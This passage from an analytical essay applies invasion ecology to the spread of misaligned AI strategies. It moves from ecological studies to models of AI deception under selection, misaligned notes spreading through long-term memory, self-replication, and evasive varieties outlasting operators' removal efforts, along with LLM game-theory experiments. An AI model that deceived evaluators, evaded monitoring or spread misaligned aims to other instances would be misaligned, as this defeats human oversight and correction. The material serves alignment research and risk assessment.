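The experiment measures the combined strength of all the differences between the species but doesn't show which ones matter. The species differed in many ways that might matter. For example, their root depths ranged from 50 to 169 centimetres, and their seeds ripened at different times from mid-April to late August.

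### When the answer changes with time or place

Most invasion experiments are short, and the competitors may evolve after the experiment ends. Hausch, Fox and Vamosi (2017), in *Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence*, kept two species of bean beetle on a mixture of adzuki beans and lentils, together in some dishes and apart in others. After 4, 8 or 12 generations, they tested how well each species could invade the other, with three or four replicates per treatment at each stage. The invader began at about 15% of its normal numbers, so it was much less rare than the theory assumes.

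One beetle species, *C. chinensis*, became a better invader the longer it had evolved, because it adapted to lentils without getting worse at using adzuki beans. This happened whether or not it had lived with its competitor. The other species did not improve. Twelve generations take about nine months, so a measured invasion rate can be out of date within a year.

Small experiments can also miss differences between places. In *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, Johnson and Williams (2020) grew sea blush and corn salad, two related wildflowers, in pots with 0, 4, 10 or 20 neighbours, under wet and dry conditions. Sea blush is native to western Canada, and corn salad arrived there as early as the 1880s. From the seed counts, the researchers calculated that sea blush would drive out corn salad under both conditions.

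Yet both plants are common at the same sites. Johnson and Williams counted them in 140 plots, each a tenth of a square metre, and found that corn salad was scarcer where sea blush was abundant. The prediction therefore seems to hold for plants growing side by side but not for a whole meadow. Johnson and Williams suggest that corn salad persists because conditions vary from patch to patch.

### How many founders an invasion needs

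Ecologists call the number of individuals that people release *propagule pressure*. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of how propagule pressure affects whether a species establishes a lasting population. Larger releases succeeded more often, with an average correlation of about 0.44. The correlation was about as strong in historical records as in experiments, and weaker for plants than for animals.

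Eleven of the studies were experiments with raw data on successes and failures. In these, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success by 11, with a plausible range of 7 to 18.5. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 founders. Cassey and colleagues conclude that authorities must keep releases to fewer than 10 individuals to be fairly confident that a species will not establish.

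We can compare this figure with the survival formula for independent founders. If each founder's line fails with probability q, the odds that at least one of n lines succeeds are

(1/q)ⁿ − 1

Multiplying n by ten multiplies these odds by at least ten, and by much more once success is likely. The experiments therefore agree with the formula for founders that each have a small chance of success. A strong Allee effect would make success rise more steeply, so it does not seem typical in these experiments, although it could still matter for particular species.

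The record of introduced birds fits the formula much less well. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, analysed 832 introductions around the world. Releasing ten times as many birds multiplied the odds of success by only 1.4 in a simple analysis, and by 2.6 when they accounted for the type of bird and the location.

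The increase from 1.4 to 2.6 shows how field records confound the quality of invaders with the number released. People tended to release game birds in large groups, but game birds are less likely to establish from a group of a given size. The simple analysis therefore understated how effective large releases were.

Even 2.6 is far below the formula's minimum of ten, probably because birds released in the same place face the same conditions. Blackburn and colleagues point out that many introductions failed because the location was unsuitable, which no number of founders can overcome. If half of all locations are unsuitable, the success rate cannot exceed 50%. In their analysis, the number of founders accounted for about 12% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the type of bird and the location raised this to 48%.

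Blackburn and colleagues were replying to Moulton and Cropper (2019), who argued in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* that the data did not support the effect. They found no trend among releases of 2 to 10 birds. Releases of two birds succeeded in 18 of 67 cases (27%) and releases of ten birds in 4 of 17 (24%). Blackburn and colleagues objected that these small releases make up only 27% of the data and that success should be low throughout such a narrow range. They found a clear effect in the full data and among releases of 2 to 49 birds.

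Blackburn and colleagues are right about the data as a whole, but the flat stretch is still surprising. If two birds succeed 27% of the time and founders are independent, ten birds should succeed 79% of the time. Differences between species and places may have mattered more than a few extra birds. Some records may also omit later releases, so some populations that appear to have grown from one pair may have had more founders.

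Moulton and Cropper also raised the possibility that large releases were a result of success, because early success led people to release more birds. Blackburn and colleagues replied that earlier work found no consistent sign of this, and that the effect of release size also appears when birds arrived in a single release. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers decide in advance how many individuals to release.

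### The tens rule

By a well-known rule of thumb, about one in ten introduced species becomes established, and about one in ten of those becomes invasive, meaning that it spreads widely or does harm. That makes about 1% of introduced species invasive. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* recounts that the rule came from species people had brought to Britain. Its originators already knew that organisms released to control weeds were an exception. These organisms established themselves 61% of the time, partly because people released them in large numbers.

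Later data mostly contradict the tens rule. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) found a success rate of about 50% at each step, so about a quarter of introduced vertebrates went on to spread. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that, for plants and invertebrates, Jeschke and Petr Pyšek found no empirical support for the rule and proposed 25% instead.

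The largest test for plants is *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024), which used a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive species. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary of the result by the Northeast Climate Adaptation Science Center in the US, reports that plant invasions are more common than the rule suggests and that the original estimate rested on small samples from a few places in Britain and Australia.

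The share of introduced species found to be invasive also depends on when one counts. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of the 26,242 plant species introduced to Australia are invasive. That is 10%, ten times the 1% that the rule predicts. Researchers expect another 5,907 of the introduced species to become weeds, which would raise the share to 33%.

Unrecorded failures distort the rule in the other direction. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that in most cases we know nothing of the introductions that failed. Suppose 1,000 species arrive and 100 become established, but observers notice only 100 of the 900 failures. The success rate will appear to be 50% when it is really 10%. This could partly explain some of the high estimates, though it affects the second step, from established to invasive, less because established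 species are easier to find.

Regular monitoring can reveal failed invasions. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* tracked native species as they colonised patches of habitat. Species that remained rare in a patch typically appeared for one year and then vanished. Surveys once a decade would have missed most of these brief colonisations.

Reports of AI incidents may have the same gap, since a misaligned strategy that dies out after a few runs may go unreported. Counting only reported cases would then make misaligned strategies look better at spreading than they are.

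### Whether diverse communities keep invaders out

In theory, a community with more species leaves fewer resources unused and should be harder to enter. Ecologists call this *biotic resistance*. Predators, parasites and diseases can also keep newcomers out.

The field evidence for biotic resistance is weak. Jeschke et al. (2012) reviewed studies of six hypotheses about invasions and found less support for biotic resistance and the tens rule than for hypotheses such as enemy release, which holds that invaders thrive because they have left their natural enemies behind. Support for all six had declined over time. Jeschke and Strayer's comparison of Europe and North America did not support the idea that North America resists invaders better because its wildlife is richer and less disturbed.

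These field comparisons cannot isolate the effect of diversity, because places with many native species also differ in climate, soil and the number of newcomers that people bring. The five-species bacterial experiment avoids this problem, and its invaders also usually succeeded, whether they faced one resident species or four. But all five species could coexist, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an arbitrary outside species could invade. A fair test would need invaders chosen without regard to how well they coexist with the residents.

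### Long delays before a rapid spread

Many introduced species stay scarce for decades before they spread. *Projecting global shifts in the invasive potential of Bidens pilosa L.* reconstructed the history of one such weed, which reached new continents along shipping routes. Its recorded occurrences rose slowly for the first 25 years on a new continent, then increased massively after about 75 years. The study links the delay to adaptation and changes in its surroundings.

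Such delays do not require any change in the invader or its environment. Suppose a plant starts with 10 individuals, grows by 10% a year and goes unnoticed until there are 10,000. Reaching that number takes about 72 years, but reaching 100,000 takes only 24 more. To show that something changed, researchers need evidence that the growth rate increased, not just a count that suddenly looks large.

*Mapping Gaps in Current Knowledge on the Biology and Ecology* (2026) looked for such changes in five fish species that have invaded the Mediterranean. It divided the sea into 10-kilometre squares and tracked how many each species had reached. The rate of expansion changed at identifiable points for all five. Two species, the bluespotted cornetfish and the silver-cheeked toadfish, spread slowly at first and then rapidly. The cornetfish's spread levelled off after 2021 and the toadfish's after 2020.

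This S-shaped pattern resembles the logistic curve, but it shows the area an invader has reached, whereas the curve in the theory shows its share of a population. A species can be present in every square and still be rare in all of them. The curves also depend on how hard people looked for the fish. Leaving out sources that scientific databases do not index changed the curves by only 1% to 4%, but a general rise in public interest could make a steady spread appear to accelerate.

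## Mathematical models of competing AI systems

Biologists can measure invasion fitness by counting organisms. Almost no comparable counts exist for misaligned strategies in deployed AI systems, so researchers rely more on models. A simple formula shows which quantities determine whether a rare strategy spreads, and several recent models describe some of them in more detail.

### An invasion condition for AI

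The equation for the number of misaligned systems included copying, conversion and removal. A version for m, their share of all AI systems, can also include new cases that arise independently. While m is small, it changes at a rate of roughly

dm/dt = m(g − c + k) + u

- g is how much faster misaligned systems gain copies or computing power than other systems do.
- c and k are the removal and conversion rates, as before.
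- u is the rate at which training or deployment produces new cases, as a share of all systems.

The strategy's invasion fitness is g − c + k. This formula applies invasion theory to AI as an illustration, and the weekly rates below are only examples.

Suppose misaligned systems grow 2% a week more slowly than the others (g = −0.02), operators remove 10% of them a week (c = 0.10), and each converts 0.09 other systems a week (k = 0.09). Invasion fitness is then −0.03, so the strategy cannot invade. But if 0.1% of all systems become misaligned each week for other reasons (u = 0.001), the strategy does not disappear either. Its share settles where losses equal new cases:

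0.03 × m = 0.001, so m = 3.3%

Harmful mutations persist in living populations in the same way, because new ones keep arising. Removing every misaligned system at once would not keep the misaligned share down, since it would return to half its old level after 23 weeks. Halving u would permanently halve the share, and doubling c to 0.20 would lower the share to 0.8%.

If k is 0.15 instead of 0.09, invasion fitness becomes +0.03, and the strategy's share doubles about every 23 weeks even if no new cases appear.

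The two situations are hard to tell apart at first. A strategy that starts from zero has a 0.9% share after 10 weeks if it cannot invade and a 1.2% share if it can. After 40 weeks, the shares are 2.3% and 7.7%. A rising share therefore doesn't prove that a strategy is invading.

As the strategy spreads, misaligned systems have fewer others to convert or outgrow, so g + k shrinks in proportion to 1 − m. If operators correct the systems they catch, and misaligned systems can convert them again, the spread stops when 0.13(1 − m) falls to 0.10, which happens when about 23% of systems are misaligned. New cases raise this to about 25%. If operators instead delete the systems they catch, and the remaining systems of both types multiply to fill the gap, the strategy can spread to the whole population.

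### What the four rates stand for

The growth difference g depends mainly on which systems people choose to run. It is positive if a misaligned strategy makes a system look more useful, so customers buy more of its services, and negative if the strategy makes the system worse at its job. Systems that copy themselves could also raise g. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. These experiments show that systems can copy themselves, but g depends on how often they do so and how long the copies survive.

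Vaid's experiments measured part of k. Seeing a teammate cheat successfully raised the share of agents who cheated by 90 percentage points. If each misaligned system had that effect on one other system every ten weeks, k would be 0.09; every six weeks, it would be 0.15. Agents on a shared project may read each other's work many times a day, so k could be far higher. But if the behaviour ends with the session, the removal rate is also high. If conversion requires several misaligned systems acting together, k is close to zero when the strategy is rare, which creates an Allee effect.

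Conversion can also work through memory. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical AI that behaves well nearly all the time but occasionally leaves a note in its long-term memory urging future instances to pursue an aim its developers have not approved. Instances that adopt the aim have a reason to write more such notes. Audits before deployment could miss the problem because the notes accumulate only later. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples when it published the article.

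One of its proposed remedies is to delete long-term memory periodically. Suppose the strategy exists only in memory and would spread at the faster rate above. If operators erase all memory every ten weeks, the strategy's share never exceeds 1.2%, because each invasion has to start from zero. Operators would also lose anything useful the systems had remembered.

Developers could estimate u by running many fresh copies of a model and counting how many misbehave, but rare failures are easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. If a company then runs the model ten million times a week, the failure would occur about 100 times a week.

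### A family tree of self-designed programs

In the formula, g is constant, but it may vary if AI systems design their own successors, because a system could gain computing power while designing poor successors, or lose it while designing good ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this situation.

Each program in the model suggests successors with certain probabilities, which depend on its code. Humans decide how much computing power to give its descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. If yᵢ(t) is the abundance of program i in generation t, fᵢ its fitness and Qⱼᵢ the probability that it designs program j, then

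yⱼ(t + 1) = Σᵢ Qⱼᵢ fᵢ yᵢ(t)

Biologists use the same equation for organisms that mutate, but the possible changes differ. A DNA mutation is small and random, and a later mutation can reverse it. An AI could design a program very unlike itself, and the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore arranges programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which development never returns to an earlier point.

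To predict which branches last, Harris defines a *lineage exponent*. Let Z(s) be the total abundance of a program's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of the program. Then

lineage exponent = the limit, as s becomes very large, of Z(s)^(1/s)

This is the factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. Its logarithm has the same form as invasion fitness.

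For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three generations, A's lineage still has a size of 3, while B's has grown to 4 and keeps doubling every generation. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so A's share falls towards zero. A new AI system's success in its first generation can therefore be a poor guide to whether its lineage will spread.

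Harris proves that any lineage becomes a negligible share of the population if its exponent is lower than that of the whole population. Fitness can still fall, even to zero, if every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is slightly less fit than the last, because there is then nothing to select between.

### The locking condition

Fitness rises to its maximum under a condition that Harris calls *η-locking*. Every program must produce a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. The locked copy has the same fitness and only produces further copies of itself. Fitness must also have an upper limit.

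To see why, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 10%, and pick any level between 1.8 and 2, such as 1.9. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation. All other programs together multiply by at most 1.9. Those with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't exceed that rate, and those that are fitter but not locked lose at least 10% of their descendants to the first group as locked copies, which leaves a factor of at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The first group therefore takes over. The argument works for any level just below 2, so nearly the whole population ends up close to the limit.

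The result fails without an upper limit. A new program may be so successful that its descendants outnumber all earlier programs, even if most of those descendants are useless. If this keeps happening, useless programs can repeatedly make up a share of nearly 1 − η of the population.

High fitness may also be a poor indicator of safety. Harris points out that if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, expected harm can remain very large even as the share of such programs approaches zero.

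### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. Programs pass on the two parts independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, the population evolves towards the maximum of both parts.

Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception can add up to 2. Only a program with the maximum of both reaches the highest possible fitness, 12. If equally capable deceivers with a fitness of 12 appear in a population of honest programs with a fitness of 10, the ratio of deceivers to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Deceivers would go from 1 in 10,000 to half the population in about 51 generations.

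The proof shows that selection maximises whatever contribution deception makes to fitness. If evaluators reliably detected deceivers and cut off their computing power, honesty would be the most successful strategy and would spread. Whether deception spreads therefore depends on how easily programs can fool the evaluators. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined task, rather than by human judgement. Programs could still learn to cheat on the task, but they would gain nothing from misleading people.

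The model omits much that could matter to an invasion. Its AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another or to human behaviour, so there is no conversion and k is zero. A program's fitness doesn't depend on which others are common, so there is no frequency dependence and no benefit from clustering. The tree also excludes merging two programs or reusing old code, both of which software developers do routinely.

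Harris does allow for something like u. The size of a lineage depends only on the fitness of its members, but programs outside it can independently acquire a trait such as deception, so the equation for a trait contains an extra term, which Harris calls immigration. A misaligned strategy that arises in many lineages could persist even if every lineage that carried it eventually died out.

### Alignment tests as a source of selection

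Developers test whether models are aligned and then build on those that do well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats this as evolution. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it does. Models that score better on the test are more likely to have offspring. Beliefs that look good but do harm count as deceptive.

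In the simplest version, both numbers come from normal distributions with a correlation of ρ. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Deceptive beliefs, which look good on the test but are harmful, make up 25% of beliefs if the test is unrelated to real value, 10% if the correlation (ρ) between them is 0.8, and none if it is perfect. When Eicher ran the simulation with ρ = 0, the deceptive share rose to 35% on average because selection removed beliefs that looked bad and kept those that looked good, half of which were harmful.

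In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters, one beneficial, one neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final deceptive share was 32%. That 32% includes every belief that looks good and does harm, even those from the other two clusters, so selection did not triple the deceptive share.

Stronger selection did not make models better. With random mutations, which replace some of a model's beliefs, models under the strongest selection scored 0.96 on the test, compared with 0.70 without mutations. But their real value was slightly negative (−0.083), and lower than under weak selection (−0.058).

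Eicher also tried several remedies. On its own, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value. An evaluator that gradually became better at recognising real value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both measures with mutations reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

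Real value has no direct effect on reproduction in these simulations, so nobody withdraws a model for doing harm. In practice, developers can learn from such failures, which would make deceptive beliefs less successful than they are in the simulations.

Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, applies the replicator equation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Under ideal conditions this training produces aligned behaviour, but biased judges can cause it to reward misaligned behaviour.

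A small bias towards flattery in people's judgements may be enough to make it spread during training. Suppose people approve of 80% of honest answers. Flattery becomes rarer if they approve of 70% of flattering answers, but spreads if they approve of 90%. The competitors here are behaviours within one model in training. If flattery wins, every copy of the finished model may flatter from the start, without the strategy ever having to invade a population of deployed systems.

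### Does natural selection favour selfish AIs?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would produce selfish AIs. Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, and Hendrycks expected AI systems to have all three. Companies and governments would adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and those agents would tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

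In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that this does not follow. They point out that dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in reproductive success, yet many breeds are docile because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich compare AI evolution to domestication because people currently decide which AI systems to develop and release. They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill.

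Competition does not always make technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, under pressure from customers, regulators and the courts. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than either technology and that engineers understand its inner workings less well.

Hendrycks expects g to be positive for selfish strategies, while Boudry and Friederich expect human selection to make it negative. Boudry and Friederich are right that evolution alone does not determine the sign of g, which depends on what people reward and what they can see. As evidence that selection works against deception, Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI companies retrain models when they notice it. But retraining acts only on the deception that people notice, and in the models of Harris and Eicher, deception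 spreads because evaluators mistake it for quality.

Boudry and Friederich consider this objection circular, because an AI that hides selfish aims from its breeders must already have such aims. That is a fair reply to stories about scheming AIs, but it does not cover Eicher's simulation, where harmful beliefs spread without any aims because they score well. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. If so, deception adds nothing to g and Harris's result does not apply. Boudry's claim seems too strong for models that people keep, copy or build on because of how they perform in evaluations.

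### Sharing, many breeders and evasion

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI developers borrow ideas from each other so freely that lines of descent become tangled, which weakens natural selection. But sharing can help a strategy invade, because a strategy that passes from one system to another becomes more common through k even if humans control every act of copying. Sharing can also help remove misaligned strategies, because a correction developed for one system can spread to others.

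Other researchers doubt that human control will last. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that many parties already select among models with freely available weights. A company may select for docility, but later users may prefer versions that hold people's attention or evade filters.

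Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred plants and animals without central planning, and that varied preferences make it less likely that one dangerous type will prevail everywhere. This is a good argument against a uniform outcome, but a strategy can still invade in a single setting. If its invasion fitness is −0.03 in most settings and +0.03 in one, it can grow in that one and keep introducing new cases into the others.

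The two sides also disagree about whether selection for intelligence weakens control. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders could control farm animals partly because they did not select them for intelligence, whereas developers do select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can do little except choose moves, so they are weak evidence about agents that write code and use computers.

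Müller and colleagues argue that unless control is 100% effective, it favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose g + k is 0.07 and operators remove ordinary misaligned systems at a rate of 0.10 a week, but an evasive variety at only 0.05. The ordinary kind shrinks by about 3% a week while the evasive kind grows by about 2%. If 1% of the misaligned systems are evasive at first, operators would see the total number fall for 100 weeks (nearly two years), to about 12% of its original level, before it started to rise.

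Boudry accepts that eradication attempts would select for evasion if AI systems reproduced on their own, but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people keep writing new viruses. Viruses may therefore persist largely through u, which makes their history weaker evidence about programs that evolve by themselves.

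Breeders can also make mistakes. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that people will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry responds that breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics. Yet he and Friederich mention that traditional breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

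Both sides still support strict limits on self-replicating AI systems. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing them, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction. Such control would limit g, but a strategy could still spread by conversion.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system in which an AI operates, not just the model. The invasion condition gives one possible threshold, g + k = c. With the growth and removal rates used at the start, a misaligned strategy can invade if each system that follows it converts more than 0.12 others a week.

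## Experiments in which success decides which AI strategies multiply

A misaligned strategy gains copies if the people who choose AI systems find it advantageous. Several research groups have simulated this by having language models play games against each other and copying the strategies with the highest payoffs. Most of these experiments begin with several strategies in equal or similar numbers, so they don't test invasion when rare. For example, tit-for-tat can beat constant defection when the two start in equal numbers, but if players meet at random, it cannot invade a population of constant defectors while rare. Where researchers have published the payoffs, we can calculate by hand whether a rare strategy would invade.

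### Twelve agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four language models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, and a model from the same company turned them into code. There were three kinds of prompt: a direct request, a version that disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and one in which the model criticised and revised its first attempt. The four models and three kinds of prompt produced 12 sets of strategies. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

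Selection followed a Moran process with 12 agents and no mutation, and each run continued until only one attitude was left. Zúñiga Bolívar ran every condition 500 times.

When each attitude started with four agents, the aggressive one took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the set, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 sets, but their lead over neutral agents was often narrow, because the two behave almost identically when nobody is aggressive. When aggressive agents started with eight of the 12 places, they won in 12% to 65% of runs, still less than their initial share of 67%. This result weakened when agents made mistakes. With 10% of moves flipped at random, aggressive agents that started with eight places won in 52% to 77% of runs, and exceeded 67% in three sets.

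Neither starting point includes a rare aggressor, but we can apply the ESS test using the published payoffs per round. Three of the 12 sets show the range of results. The last column gives the chance that a single aggressor takes over from 11 cooperators, calculated with the fixation formula and with fitness equal to average payoff.

| Strategies | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative | One aggressor takes over |
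|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct prompt | 1.000 | 1.893 | 1.890 | 2.982 | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-revised | 2.432 | 2.820 | 2.772 | 2.997 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised game | 1.290 | 1.796 | 0.985 | 2.574 | 3.4% |

In the first row, a rare aggressor cannot invade because it earns 1.893 while the cooperators around it earn 2.982. A rare cooperator can invade a population of aggressors, since it earns 1.890 and the aggressors earn 1.000. In all 12 sets, cooperators resist a rare aggressor, and a lone aggressor is less likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, whose chance is 8.3%.

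In three sets, all from Gemini models, a rare cooperator cannot invade aggressors either, which makes the outcome a priority effect. In the last row of the table, the cooperator's loss is 1.290 − 0.985 = 0.305 and its gain is 2.574 − 1.796 = 0.778, so cooperators must make up about 28% of the population before they do better than aggressors. They made up only 17% when aggressors started with eight places, which may be why aggressors did best with this set.

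Neutral agents could drift into a population of cooperative agents, as Mice do among Retaliators. This drift would not give aggressive agents an advantage over cooperative ones, because in all 12 sets aggressive agents earn less from neutral agents than cooperative agents do.

### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

Richard Willis, who had devised the protocol that Zúñiga Bolívar used, obtained a much less encouraging result with larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their AI assistant. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the attitudes were Collective and Selfish. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies per attitude. There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

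- In the public goods game, players keep 1 point or contribute it. Contributions double and everyone shares them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes, and players who don't contribute keep 1 point.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource gently or intensively, and it regrows more slowly if they take too much.

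In each generation, users played at least four games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each then compared payoffs with one other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users therefore copied equally successful peers half of the time and the most successful possible peer 73% of the time. A strategy that earns 0.1 more than its rival gains on it by about 5% per generation. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance each of changing at random.

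These are the averages over 100 runs after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total payoff and 100% for the best.

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

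The users started with a mixture of preferences, so this does not test invasion when rare either. Mutation does introduce rare types later, at about one change of attitude per generation. But mutation alone would also keep Collective users at the 11% seen in the large public goods groups if their share otherwise fell by about 2% per generation, so that 11% does not show that they can invade.

We can apply the ESS test to a single round of the public goods game. When everyone contributes, each player earns 2 points. A lone free-rider keeps 1 point and also receives a share of the others' contributions, for a total of 2.5 in a group of 4 and 2.97 in a group of 64. Free-riding therefore invades in both cases, but its advantage is about twice as large in the larger group. When nobody contributes, everyone earns 1 point, while a lone contributor would earn 0.5 in the group of 4 and 0.03 in the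 group of 64, so free-riding is an ESS.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because more of them consist entirely of Collective users. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four consists only of them, and practically no groups of 64 do. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a player in any group earns more in a given round by not contributing. Small groups can protect cooperation only if players respond to each other. A player who stops contributing makes up a third of each other member's co-players in a group of four, which may be enough to make them stop too, but less than 2% in a group of 64.

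### Why the two results differ

Zúñiga Bolívar noted the apparent conflict with the larger study and left open whether population size or the selection rule explains it. The choice of models probably doesn't explain it, because both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini. The model's aggressive strategies won at most 12% of the error-free prisoner's dilemma runs that began from equal shares. But with groups of 64, its Selfish strategies ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

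The difference more likely comes from the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent faces a single opponent for 1,000 rounds and can retaliate without hurting anyone else. In the group games, players see only how many others cooperated, so anyone who retaliates by withholding a contribution hurts the whole group. When Willis and colleagues changed only the group size, from 64 to 4, the share of Collective users rose in all three games. Selfish users were still the majority in two of them, so group size does not explain the whole difference.

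Language models wrote the strategies in both studies. In the prisoner's dilemma study, each population used strategies from a single model, whereas Willis's simulated users could switch to whichever of three models exploited the others best.

The strength of selection made less difference. In groups of 64, the share of Collective users fell to between 3% and 6% when Willis and colleagues made copying four times as sensitive to payoffs, and rose to between 23% and 36%, still a minority, when they made it a quarter as sensitive. They did not try a Moran process.

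Population size may even have the opposite effect. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied population size in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* while keeping the game and the models the same. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If they contribute fewer than 120 units in total, everyone loses their savings with probability p. Five language models played the game directly instead of writing strategies in advance. For each pair of models, the researchers tested every split of the six seats, including one newcomer among five residents, and measured what each model earned.

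They then calculated which models would spread if players copied by payoff and new types arrived one at a time, as standard invasion theory assumes. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing invasion when rare. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, a model that usually skipped the last contribution. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. At p = 0.1, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in both populations.

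A simple case shows why. Suppose p is 0.9 and one player who skips the last round joins five who always contribute 2. They collect 118 units and miss the target. The skipper has saved 22 units and keeps them with a 10% chance, for an average of 2.2, while the others average 2.0. If these six are the whole population, the skipper is the most successful player and others copy it. In a population of 30 with random groups, most fair contributors never meet the skipper and keep 20 units. Their average is

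(24/29) × 20 + (5/29) × 2 = 16.9

so the skipper is far behind. Huynh and colleagues found that the favoured model changed once the population reached seven or eight, just above the size of one group. A small population therefore helps a type that harms its neighbours more than itself. This makes it unlikely that the population of 12 was what protected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Agents that read each other's programs

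In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before choosing a move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the model Kimi K2 write such programs with one of three objectives. All three were to maximise its score, but one also required it to cooperate where possible and avoid deception, another allowed it to mislead its opponent, and the third added no such guidance.

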